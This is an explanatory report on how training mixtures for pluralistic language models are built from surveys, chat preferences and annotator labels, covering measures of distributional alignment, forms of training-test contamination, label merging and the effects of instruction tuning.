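# Training Data for Pluralistic Models: Mixing Surveys, Preferences and Labels, and the Overlap with Evaluation Benchmarks

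## Background: pluralistic models, their training data and contamination

A pluralistic model is a language model meant to represent, or adapt to, the differing views of many people. Developers train most ordinary chat models toward the answer an average rater prefers, and on contested questions these models tend to give one answer far more often than people do. Some researchers try to change this by training on material in which people visibly disagree, such as opinion surveys, debates, ratings of chatbot replies and hate-speech labels. They convert many such datasets to one format and combine them into a training mixture. A mixture that wide can easily contain questions that researchers later use to test the model. Contamination is the presence in training data of evaluation items, or of material that reveals them, and it can make a model look better than it is.

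### Questions with no single correct answer

In early 2025 Pew Research Center asked 5,123 US adults whether the government should take steps to restrict false information online, even if that limits freedom of information. About half (51%) said it should, including 58% of Democrats and Democratic leaners and 43% of Republicans and Republican leaners (*Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online*, 2025). People who agree on every fact can still weigh the harm of falsehoods against the harm of censorship differently, so better information would not settle the matter. Support was higher, at 60%, when the question was about technology companies instead of the government, and in 2023, 70% of Democrats favored government restrictions. A figure for what Americans think is therefore definite only for a given wording, population and date.

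*Position* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024), a roadmap for research on pluralistic models, distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if nearly everyone, whatever their background, would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a sizable part of the population would agree. The false-information question has several reasonable answers and no correct one. The roadmap describes three ways a model can be pluralistic about such a question.

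An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked whether false information should be restricted, the model would set out the case for restriction, the case for leaving speech alone, and positions in between, such as leaving the job to companies. To test this, researchers need a list of the reasonable answers, perhaps from a survey, and can then count how many the response covers. Drawing up the list is the hard part, because if it includes fringe positions, the model will present a false balance.

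A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that the user specifies. If the user told it to put free expression above everything else, it would argue against restriction. But some perspectives, such as that of "a Republican", do not determine an answer. In the Pew survey, 55% of Republicans preferred to protect freedom of information and 43% preferred restrictions, so a model that always argues against restriction when answering as a Republican is stereotyping Republicans based on a modest majority.

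A prompt can also describe a single person. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) use the term in-context steerability for the ability to shift predictions to fit new information in the prompt, such as one person's earlier survey answers. They distinguish this from the more familiar use of examples in a prompt, which is to bring out a skill the model already has, such as translation.

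A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A model matched to US adults in early 2025 would favor government restrictions in about 51% of its replies. Distributional alignment is how closely a model's probabilities over answers match the shares of people who give them. This property is useful for simulating surveys but poorly suited to a customer-service bot. The model would also express harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

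Success at one of these does not imply success at another, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that each needs its own test. They add that anyone claiming pluralism must state whose views are the target. In their hypothetical example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups predicts 20% and 80%. Its estimate for the whole population, 50%, is correct, but its estimate for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

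### How developers train models, and on what

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The result, called a pretrained or base model, continues the text it is given without stopping at a natural end point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model completes it with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and, some lines later, an international convention on plant varieties.

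All later training is post-training, which Lambert divides by method. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on examples of the output they want. In preference fine-tuning, they use judgments about which answer is better. The older version first trains a separate reward model to predict these judgments, then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The newest method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It commonly uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model produces several answers to one prompt and training favors those that score above the others. An instruction-tuned model is a post-trained model that follows requests, such as a chat model.

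Training mixtures for pluralistic models draw on four kinds of data. One is surveys, which record the option each respondent chose, often with their age, party or country. Some survey datasets keep individual answers, while others keep only group totals. Totals are enough to train a model to match how a population answers, but a model can learn to predict a person's answers from their earlier ones only if the dataset keeps each person's answers together.

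Preference comparisons record which of two chatbot replies someone liked better. These are opinions too, but the datasets often don't preserve disagreement between annotators. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, a paper on annotator disagreement, point out that the major public preference datasets either used one annotator per example or merged several judgments into a consensus label. Research they cite on two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, found disagreement in more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

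Work on hate speech and other subjective judgments commonly uses labels from several annotators. Xu and colleagues distinguish errors in these labels, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from legitimate variation, which better annotator training will not remove. If three of five annotators call a post hateful, a majority vote records only "hateful" and loses the 60/40 split that the five separate labels would preserve.

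Some problems in mathematics, logic and code have one right answer. Disagreement about them is a mistake, so a developer wants the model to put nearly all its probability on the right answer. Mixing such problems with survey data therefore trains one model to concentrate its probability on a single answer for some prompts and to spread it across several answers for others.

### Measuring the gap between a model and people

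An invented survey question has three ordered options, scored 1, 2 and 3. People choose them in shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and a model gives them probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent. How far apart are the two distributions?

The Wasserstein distance (here Wasserstein-1) measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It is the smallest possible total of probability moved times the number of steps. On an ordered scale, this equals the sum of the absolute gaps between the two distributions' running totals. The running totals are 0.50, 0.80 and 1.00 for people and 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00 for the model, so the gaps are 0.30, 0.15 and 0, and the distance is 0.45. Here the distance also equals the difference between the average answers, 1.70 and 1.25, because all the probability moves in one direction.

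The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. With $p_i$ for people, $q_i$ for the model and $m_i$ for the average of the two, it is

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12 \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The midpoint is 0.65, 0.225 and 0.125. The sum for people is −0.131 + 0.086 + 0.094 = 0.049, and the sum for the model is 0.166 − 0.061 − 0.046 = 0.059. Their average is about 0.054 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no overlap score about 0.69. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure ignores the order of the options, so probability one step away counts the same as probability two steps away.

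Some papers report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.23 in the example, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Sorensen and colleagues used the distance in their 2024 roadmap to compare models with US answers to GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from cross-national surveys. The distance from the US public's answers was 0.36 for the pretrained Gemma 7B and 0.52 for its post-trained version. The distance was also larger after post-training in nearly every pair of models they tested, which is largely why researchers began looking for a different kind of post-training.

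Spread is how much answers vary within a group, measured by the standard deviation. For people, the average of the squared scores is 0.5×1 + 0.3×4 + 0.2×9 = 3.5. Subtracting the squared mean, 2.89, leaves a variance of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.781. The same steps for the model give a variance of 1.85 − 1.5625 = 0.2875 and a standard deviation of 0.536. The model's spread is therefore about 69% of the human spread.

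A distance alone may not show an error in the spread. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses a related measure, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which splits exactly into parts for differences in mean, standard deviation and shape. In the example the total is again 0.45, of which the mean contributes 0.20, shape 0.19 and standard deviation only 0.06. A model could lower its distance substantially by getting the mean right and still give answers that are much too uniform.

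Accuracy does worse. The table compares the example model with one that matches people perfectly and one that always picks option 1.

| Model's probabilities for options 1/2/3 | Respondents matched by its most likely answer | Respondents matched by a randomly drawn answer | Wasserstein distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Human spread kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 50% | 38% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
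| 80/15/5 | 50% | 45.5% | 0.45 | 0.054 | 69% |
| 100/0/0 | 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.216 | 0% |

All three models have the same most likely answer, which is also the most common answer among people, so a test that checks only whether a model picks the majority's option gives each of them a perfect score. Drawing each model's answers at random from its distribution is worse, because the model that matches people perfectly then gets the lowest accuracy, 38% (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², the chance that two random people agree). The same problem appears in real data. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, calculated that always giving the most common answer for each country and question would match 63.2% of respondents in a test drawn from the World Values Survey. None of the 16 models in the study scored that high, even though such answers have no spread within a country.

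Pretraining and SFT both minimize cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what people actually wrote or chose. On the example question, cross-entropy is 1.03 nats for the model that matches people, the lowest possible value, and 1.28 for the 80/15/5 model. If a developer instead uses reinforcement learning and gives one point for each match with a random respondent, the best policy is to pick option 1 every time. Cross-entropy training may also lose the match with the population if the model sees the same few answers repeatedly and memorizes them.

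### Four forms of overlap between training and test data

An exact duplicate is a training example that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. Developers usually look for duplicates by searching the training data for n-grams (runs of consecutive words or tokens) that also occur in the test, and they remove the matches, a process called decontamination. If duplicates remain and include the answers, a model can score well from memory, and it is wrong to present that score as performance on new items. This applies to surveys as much as to mathematics, because a model can also memorize a published table of percentages.

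A semantic duplicate has different wording but equivalent content. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. One of its cases involves MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. The test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. Its reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. The training data contains a function that does the same job with different variable names, by calling itself on each inner list. The two functions have very little text in common.

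On a test of reasoning or coding, this too is an error if the score is supposed to show that the model can solve unfamiliar problems. That is arguable for problems as elementary as flattening a list. Any large body of Python code will include functions that do this, and nobody would want a coding model trained without them. For such problems, the training data can stay as it is, but the claim about the test needs to change.

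Opinion questions are different again, because a developer who wants a model to reflect people's views on gun laws has every reason to train on questions about gun laws, even though users will word them in their own way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* and build their tests around it. They wrote 25 paraphrases of each survey question they chose for training and kept the original wording out of the training data. They then scored the questions covered in training separately from the rest. A good result on the covered questions is fair evidence that the model learned those opinions, but weak evidence about its answers on other subjects, which the uncovered questions test.

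Shared sources are harder to spot. No test item appears in training in any wording, but the same survey or the same respondents supply both sides. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, a set of machine-learning tasks with built-in shortcuts, give a clean numerical version. In one task many data points come from each source, such as a user or a device, and each target value is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

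The first term depends on the features $x$, so a model can learn it. The second, $b_e$, is a fixed offset for source $e$ that does not depend on them. If the source also appears in the training data, averaging its training values recovers most of the offset. A new source has no training values to average, so the error goes back up. Survey respondents can have such offsets. Someone who habitually chooses the strongest option on a scale will do so on both the training and test questions.

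Whether that is a fault depends on the claim. Having the same people in the training and test data is realistic if the aim is to predict further answers from people who have already answered some questions, but it overstates how well a model can predict the answers of strangers. The same applies to whole surveys. Ziaei trained models on 15 questions and tested them on six others, all from the same 12 countries, which supports conclusions about new questions in those countries but not about other countries. Sorensen and colleagues took the test tasks for their mixture, Spectrum Suite, from separate data sources, so they can make broader claims.

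The loosest form of overlap is practice on the same type of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, say this is not malpractice, but it does distort comparisons between models. They evaluated 56 base models. For equal pretraining compute, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After they fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each type of task, both gaps shrank to about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the newer models' apparent lead had come from more practice with that kind of question.

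For pluralistic models, the practice may be as simple as learning to reply with an option number, which Liu and colleagues had to teach their base models by SFT before they could measure anything else. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice survey items can already do this. If it does better on a new survey than a base model without that training, some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format rather than anything to do with opinions. A fair comparison would first give the base model the same practice with the format.

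## How the mixtures are assembled

Spectrum Suite is a training mixture that Sorensen and colleagues released in October 2025. They turned more than 40 sources into more than 90 tasks and about 50,100 sequences, each one a training or test example. An appendix gives the number of sequences for every task. These counts show what went into the mixture, but researchers have to train models with and without each part to find out which parts made a difference.

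### Which datasets qualify

The team wanted four sorts of data: material on which people naturally differ, such as opinions and chat preferences; large collections of interchangeable texts, such as haikus; random draws from a known distribution; and problems that require reasoning under uncertainty. Nearly all the prompts have many acceptable outputs, and the model is trained to learn how likely each one is.

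Sorensen and colleagues describe the construction as somewhat ad hoc. They looked for any language dataset with annotator IDs, which let them link several labels to the same person, and they preferred datasets where disagreement is expected. They also included datasets on opinions and online deliberation, as well as synthetic text, lists of interchangeable things, and tables. These rules don't make the mixture representative of a population, because its coverage of people and topics depends on which datasets other researchers published and whether they kept the IDs.

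To keep the data varied, the team generally took no more than 1,000 to 2,000 sequences from each source, even when far more were available. They also used each piece of data in at most one sequence, except for a couple of very small sources. This lowers the risk that a model memorizes individual answers.

### One format for every dataset

Each sequence starts with a description of the task in ordinary language, followed by a series of examples. Each example has an output, which the model learns to predict, and usually an input, such as the survey question that the output answers. A sequence of haikus needs no inputs. The model card for *explicit12b*, an unfinished model that uses the same format, defines inputs as variables the model is not responsible for predicting. During training, only errors on the outputs count, so the model isn't trained to predict the next survey question.

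All the examples in a sequence come from the same process, often one person, and the code shuffles their order. For the first output, the model has only the description and the question, so the best it can do is match how people in general would answer. By the tenth, it has nine answers from the same person and can adjust to them. One sequence can therefore train both distributional alignment and in-context steerability. In a fifth of cases, the code leaves out the description. It then ignores errors on the first output, because the model has no earlier examples from which to infer the task.

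Based on their task names, 14,531 of the 38,792 training sequences (37%) each contain data from a single individual. The share is 57% if each sequence of votes from Polis, an online discussion platform, also contains only one participant's votes.

### A respondent, an annotator and a debate post

A survey file typically has one row per respondent and one column per question. For each row, the code turns each column heading and its answer options into an input, and the recorded answer into the output. It then shuffles these input-output pairs and puts a description in front. Sorensen and colleagues give a real example from the World Values Survey, which they use for testing. The respondent, apparently from Serbia, has no confidence at all in the press, is not very happy, and considers good manners important in a child.

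The description in this example is "response ~ question + options", so it contains no information about the person. Ethnic group and the mother's education are mixed in with the other questions to predict. The lists of options also include administrative codes such as "Not asked", which a model has to learn to treat as unlikely. The same steps would work for OpinionQA, a large set of answers to US opinion surveys that supplies most of the survey data for training.

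Hate-speech data usually come with one row per rating, giving an annotator ID, a comment and a score, so the code has to group the rows by ID. Suppose an annotator gives "Go back where you came from" 5 out of 5 for hatefulness, "You people never learn" 2, and a crude joke between friends 1. The description would explain the scale, each comment would be an input and each score an output. The code can then drop the ID, which was only needed to group the ratings. Sorensen and colleagues illustrate the benefit of grouping with politeness ratings. Someone gives a friendly greeting full of strong language the highest score, 5, and the next message contains similar language. A model that relies on what most people consider polite would predict a low score, while a steerable one would predict another 5.

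ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Spectrum Suite has one task for the forum's posts and another for the posts' categories. An invented version of the posts task has the description "Posts in which people defend an opinion" and no inputs. One output is a whole post against tipping, and the next is another person's post against zoos. In the category task, a post could be the input and its category the output.

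Because the posts come from different people, a model cannot learn from this sequence to adapt to one person, though it can learn the range of views people want to defend. Neither task's name refers to replies, so the mixture seems to include debate only as one-sided statements, without counterarguments or any record of whether they worked.

Some sources have only group totals. In one GlobalOpinionQA test task, the model must write out the percentages for a country. In a printed example about confidence in the World Bank, 25% have quite a lot, 21% not very much, and 46% don't know. The example has an unfilled placeholder where the country's name should be. If the test data have the same flaw, the model must infer the country from the earlier answers.

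### What the training sequences contain

The table groups the 38,792 training sequences by source, with shares calculated from the appendix.

| Source | Sequences | Share | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polis votes | 7,452 | 19.2% | A vote on another participant's statement |
| Generated random draws | 6,600 | 17.0% | A coin flip, card or number |
| OpinionQA | 3,015 | 7.8% | A survey answer |
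| Netflix | 3,000 | 7.7% | A film someone watched, or their rating |
| Community Alignment | 2,881 | 7.4% | A choice between chatbot replies, a prompt or a reply |
| PRISM | 2,780 | 7.2% | A chat preference or a prompt |
| Jeopardy! | 2,000 | 5.2% | A quiz question or answer |
| ChangeMyView | 1,968 | 5.1% | A post or its category |
| Hate-speech annotations | 1,000 | 2.6% | One annotator's rating |
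| Six other sets with several annotators | 2,386 | 6.2% | A label for sarcasm, irony, safety and so on |
| GSM8K | 200 | 0.5% | A school mathematics problem or its answer |
| Everything else | 5,510 | 14.2% | A haiku, baby name, moral judgment and so on |

The usual maximum is 2,000 sequences. Only two individual tasks exceed it, OpinionQA answers and Polis votes, and Polis votes is the largest, at several times the maximum. Polis (including 336 sequences of comments), OpinionQA, Netflix, Community Alignment and PRISM each exceed 2,000 sequences when their tasks are combined, and together they make up half of the training split.

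Conventional survey answers make up less than 8% of the sequences in Spectrum Suite, or 27% with Polis votes included. If a model trained on it becomes better at predicting opinions, the improvement may come from data other than the surveys. For example, the model could have learned to adapt to a person from film ratings, or to spread its probability across outcomes from coin flips.

The number of sequences is also only a rough guide to how much each source contributes. In tests on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, Sorensen and colleagues used up to 16 answers from an OpinionQA respondent, 20 votes from Polis, and 71 coin flips. A vote or coin flip takes about one token, while a ChangeMyView post may take hundreds. Across the training and test splits, 47.2% of sequences have multiple-choice outputs, 41.6% free text and 11.2% numbers. Free text probably makes up a much larger share of output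 tokens than of sequences, so its influence depends on whether the training code weights tokens or sequences equally.

### Why mathematics problems and coin flips are included

GSM8K looks out of place among data on which people legitimately differ. Sorensen and colleagues do not explain why they included it, but the task names suggest a reason. There are four tasks with 50 sequences each. In one, the model answers a given question. In the others, it writes a question, a question with its answer, or a question to fit a given answer. Many word problems have the answer 12, so these three tasks fit the team's interest in large collections of interchangeable texts. Only 50 sequences, or 0.13% of the training split, require the model to solve a given problem. Another source adds 108 sequences of synthetic text modeled on GSM8K.

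The Jeopardy! data have the same structure but are larger, with 1,000 sequences for predicting answers and 1,000 for generating questions. A few tasks with right answers may also be useful because a model trained only on disputed questions could learn to spread its probability across all possible answers.

The random draws resemble the survey data more than they seem to. Each coin in the coin-flip task has its own bias, which the model has to infer from earlier flips, just as it has to infer a person's views from earlier answers. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the right probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is

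$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

The correct probability of heads on the next flip is 50% before the first flip and 67% after seven heads in ten. After those ten flips, a prediction of 99% is too extreme, and a prediction of 50% doesn't take the results into account. The developer can calculate the correct probability exactly for generated data, which isn't possible for data from people, and can produce as many examples as needed at almost no cost.

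### The training, test and capability splits

| Split | Sources | Tasks | Sequences | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 39 | 70 | 38,792 | The sources in the previous table |
| Test | 8 | 16 | 11,261 | Chatbot Arena, GlobalOpinionQA, Habermas, World Values Survey, Number Game, flight preferences, chemistry, NovaCOMET |
| Capability | 8 | 8 | 3,947 | ARC, DROP, GPQA, HellaSwag, IMDB, MMLU, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande |

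In these counts, each type of random draw is a separate source. The 50,100 sequences cover only the training and test splits, but the count of more than 90 tasks seems to include the capability split, since the training and test splits have 86 tasks between them. The capability split contains ordinary benchmarks, mostly with one right answer per question. The team uses it to check whether a change in a model is specific to tasks with many valid answers.

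The test split includes some tasks that are not about opinions. The chemistry tasks involve predicting measurements such as a compound's solubility, and Number Game involves judging whether a number belongs with some others. Most of the opinion data come from two sources. The Habermas dataset, from an experiment in which UK residents deliberated with the help of AI, supplies 38% of the test sequences, and Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, supplies another 28%. The team reports results for each task separately, so these sizes do not determine an overall score.

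The printed examples also show that some test data are less varied than the counts suggest. In the Chatbot Arena example, nine of the 13 outputs are the same request to write out the numbers from 1 to 10 with a change, so a model can do well by copying after the first few. The training and test splits have no source in common, but two surveys can contain the same question, so separate sources alone do not guarantee that test questions are absent from the training data.

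### Collecting preferences that differ

Spectrum Suite uses data that other projects collected, so it also reflects their choices about whom to ask and what to show them. Its main sources for chat preferences are PRISM, an international dataset of individual people's feedback on chatbots, and Community Alignment. PRISM provides 1,333 sequences of individual preferences, 1,393 of prompts by individual users, and 54 of prompts in general. Community Alignment provides 770 sequences of preferences and 2,111 of prompts, replies to chatbots and chatbot responses. More than half of the sequences from these two datasets therefore train a model to imitate what people or chatbots write, rather than to predict which response someone prefers.

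Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) explain that they designed it because the responses annotators usually compare are too similar to reveal how much people's preferences vary. They surveyed 15,000 people, with representative samples from the five countries, and found that preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models. They then showed that the usual ways of collecting preference data could not capture this variety, even along two of the most important dimensions on which values differ around the world.

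Suppose a user asks whether to take a job far from elderly parents, and a model puts career first in 95% of its responses and family first in 5%. Two independently sampled responses will differ on this point in only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases. In the other 90.5%, both responses give the same advice, so an annotator who would put family first has to choose on style or length. The dataset then records their preference for bullet points, for example, but not their view on family. Adding annotators would not help much, because they would compare the same pairs.

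Zhang and colleagues address this with negatively correlated sampling, which generates candidates so that if one leans one way, another is likely to lean away from it. They found that simple prompting techniques could do this, and that alignment methods then learned differing preferences much better. In the invented example, a prompt that asks for one response of each kind would make every comparison informative about family and career, giving over ten times as many informative comparisons as before.

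This argument also implies that combining more datasets has limited benefit. Keeping every annotator's ID is of little use if the annotators never had a chance to disagree about anything important. However, the method requires someone to decide which differences the candidates should show, so a disagreement that the developers have not thought of can still go unrecorded.

### Combining hate-speech datasets

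SubData is a Python library that combines ten hate-speech datasets to evaluate models rather than train them. In *SUBDATA*, Fröhling, Bernardelle and Demartini (2024) wanted to know how models that represent different political views classify content about particular groups. They might test, for example, whether a model aligned with Democrats labels more content about Black people as hateful than one aligned with Republicans. This test compares the models with each other, so it doesn't need correct labels, but it does need a consistent record of which group each post targets.

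The ten datasets name the same groups differently, so "Jewish people", "jewish" and a slur all have to become one label. Other cases require judgment, such as "africans", which may refer to race or to geographic origin. The team checked each dataset's documentation to see what the creators meant, and applied its own rules where the documentation did not help. A post with several targets becomes one entry per target. The library drops posts whose only target is "other" and removes repeated combinations of post and target.

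After these steps, SubData has 852,433 entries. Unlike Spectrum Suite, it has no limit per source, so one dataset from Jigsaw accounts for 53% of entries and the two largest together account for 82%. Only one of the ten datasets covers political groups, with 688 entries, so a finding about hostility toward these groups would depend on how one team collected and labeled its data.

The conversion also splits a post that attacks Black women into one entry about Black people and another about women, which would make it hard to detect a model that treats attacks on Black women differently from attacks on either group. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, and they neither add labels nor check the quality of existing ones. In January 2026, SubData still covered only targeted hate speech (Zhang and Fröhling, 2026).

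### What disappears when labels are merged

Five invented annotators label four posts as hateful or not.

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Cal | hateful | hateful | not | not |
| Dee and Eli | not | not | hateful | hateful |
| Share who say hateful | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Majority label | hateful | hateful | not | not |

A model that learns only the majority labels will reproduce the views of Ana, Ben and Cal. Dee and Eli are 40% of the annotators but do not affect any label. The shares show how many annotators disagreed with the majority on each post, but not that it was the same two every time. The shares could have been identical if a different pair had disagreed on each post.

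With annotator IDs, a model that has seen Dee's label for post 1 could predict the other three correctly. Without IDs, it can only guess the majority label for everyone, which is right 60% of the time. Demographic information may not be a good replacement for IDs. Fröhling and colleagues cite a study in which models fine-tuned on annotators' demographic profiles got better at predicting individuals' labels, but mainly because the profiles identified particular annotators.

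Averages, like majority votes, can hide disagreement. Five ratings of 3 have the same mean as ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 1.79 in the second. HelpSteer2, which also contributes to Spectrum Suite, originally gave only the mean of five annotators' scores. Its creators later released the individual ratings, and Xu and colleagues want this to become standard practice. They cite evidence that models trained on merged labels receive the same reward for a decisive choice whether annotators largely agreed or were divided.

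Individual labels can still omit how people judged each response. If someone picks response A over response B, the choice does not show whether they found A slightly better or B unacceptable. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend collecting ratings and written feedback along with comparisons. The Chatbot Arena task in Spectrum Suite keeps a little of this information because it has separate options for a tie and for two bad responses.

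Merging rating scales creates a further problem. Suppose five people rate a comment 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 for toxicity, and a developer wants to merge these ratings with yes-or-no labels from another dataset. If 4 and above counts as toxic, 40% of the ratings become yes. If 2 and above counts, 80% do, and the majority label changes from no to yes. The developer may create or remove disagreement between the two datasets just by choosing a threshold. SubData's standardized names for target groups do not solve this problem.

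Spectrum Suite mostly avoids converting answers to a shared scale, because each task can keep its own. An answer can be "Somewhat Agree" in one sequence and "4" in another, with its meaning given by the description or the list of options. However, the model has to learn many scales, and anyone who wants to add up answers across tasks still has to choose a conversion.

IDs also do not show who the annotators were. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found that developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022. Researchers need this information to give more weight to groups with too few annotators. Without it, they can preserve every disagreement in the data and still not know whether a 60/40 split resembles the split in any population.

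### Releasing code without the data

Sorensen and colleagues release the weights of the models they trained, but not the data in Spectrum Suite. They provide directions to the original sources and code that converts each one to the common format. The datasets are anonymized, but some contain personal information such as demographics, and the team did not want to add a privacy risk by republishing them. Fröhling and colleagues likewise leave the datasets in SubData with their original hosts.

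This lets others inspect the procedure, but rebuilding the exact mixture may be difficult. A researcher has to obtain dozens of datasets from their current hosts and accept each one's terms. The Jeopardy! questions come from a Google Drive file that a Reddit user announced in 2014, and if a file like that disappears, part of the mixture is lost. Sources can also change, as HelpSteer2 did when its creators added individual ratings. Where the team used only a small part of a large source, reproducing the selection requires the same version of the data and the same random choices in the code.

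A close copy of the training data is probably good enough to check whether the general method works. It is less suitable for checking contamination, where a single question can matter. An outsider has to reconstruct the training data before searching it for a test item. If the reconstruction uses a different sample of OpinionQA, failing to find the item does not prove that the original model never trained on it.

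## What training on a whole mixture does

Sorensen and colleagues used a method they call Spectrum Tuning to train three language models on the training split of Spectrum Suite: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each, they compared the pretrained model, the developer's instruction-tuned model, and the pretrained model after Spectrum Tuning. The instruction-tuned version is fairly easy to beat on questions with many valid answers, because ordinary post-training tends to make models worse at them. The pretrained version is a harder test, because pretraining already teaches a model to estimate how likely each continuation is.

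### The training procedure

Spectrum Tuning is supervised fine-tuning on the sequences described in the previous section. The code shuffles the examples, drops the description a fifth of the time, and computes cross-entropy only on the outputs. It puts a marker before each part and an end marker after each output. The end markers count toward the loss, which teaches the model to stop after an answer. Training ends after one pass through the data, which limits how much the model can memorize individual answers.

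The main runs used 38,792 sequences in batches of 2,048, which makes only about 19 weight updates, at a low learning rate. A model probably can't learn many new facts about people's opinions in so few updates. The training seems more likely to change how the model uses what it learned in pretraining.

### Why individual answers teach a model the shares

Most of the survey data never state that 50% of people chose option 1. They contain one person's answer at a time, and the loss treats each answer as the right one. The shares come from averaging. If $p_i$ is the share of people who choose option $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's probability for it, the average loss over many respondents is

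$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the population's shares. The average slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for option $i$, before scores are converted to probabilities, is $q_i - p_i$. In the invented question from the background section, people's shares were 50/30/20 and the model's probabilities were 80/15/5, so training pushes the score for option 1 down with an average strength of 0.30 and the other two up with 0.15 each.

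Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested whether samples are enough to train on by asking models for random numbers from distributions they knew exactly. One version of their training used the full set of correct probabilities, and the other used only numbers drawn from the distribution. With an equal number of updates, the two versions' results were statistically indistinguishable.

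The same loss has the opposite effect on ordinary instruction data. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that if every prompt has a single target response, the loss is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can exaggerate small differences too. With a reward $r$ and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy is

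$$\pi^\star(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting model gives one view 55% and the other 45%, and the first earns 0.1 more reward because slightly more annotators liked it. With $\beta = 20$, training multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, and the 55% becomes 90%.

A model trained on varied answers still needs enough of them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures diversity by the collision probability, the chance that two draws give the same answer. In the invented example, it is 0.38 for people and 0.665 for the 80/15/5 model. The paper's analysis shows that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias toward too little or too much diversity, although a small sample can leave a model with either. A model that exactly reproduced the answers of five random people would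 have too little diversity, with an expected collision probability of 0.38 + 0.62/5, or about 0.50. In all the paper's experiments, more data from the target population moved the model's diversity toward the population's.

Shuffling keeps the model from learning the order of a list. One task in the mixture asks for random countries in Asia, without repeats. If the list were alphabetical, Afghanistan would always come first, and the model would learn to start there and work through the alphabet. After shuffling, every country is equally likely to come first, so the model gets the lowest loss by giving them all the same probability. Sorensen and colleagues think this is largely why the method makes outputs more diverse, but they call it an intuition, and none of their ablations (training runs that change one part of the method) removes the shuffling.

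If survey questions came in a fixed order, the model would always predict the early ones with little information about the respondent and the late ones with a lot. With shuffling, any question can come first or last.

### What ordinary instruction tuning takes away

To measure in-context steerability, the team put a description and several examples into the prompt and had the model predict the next output. They recorded accuracy and loss, averaged over different numbers of examples. They tried three prompt formats for the instruction-tuned models and kept the best one for each model, so an awkward format is unlikely to explain the results.

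Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons between a pretrained model and its tuned version, raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33 (the published counts leave one out). Two of the seven improvements were in predicting someone's chatbot preferences, which is close to what chat models are trained for. On eight ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, instruction tuning significantly raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Instruction-tuned models can therefore still use examples that show which skill a task needs, but they do worse when the examples contain new information, such as what one person thinks.

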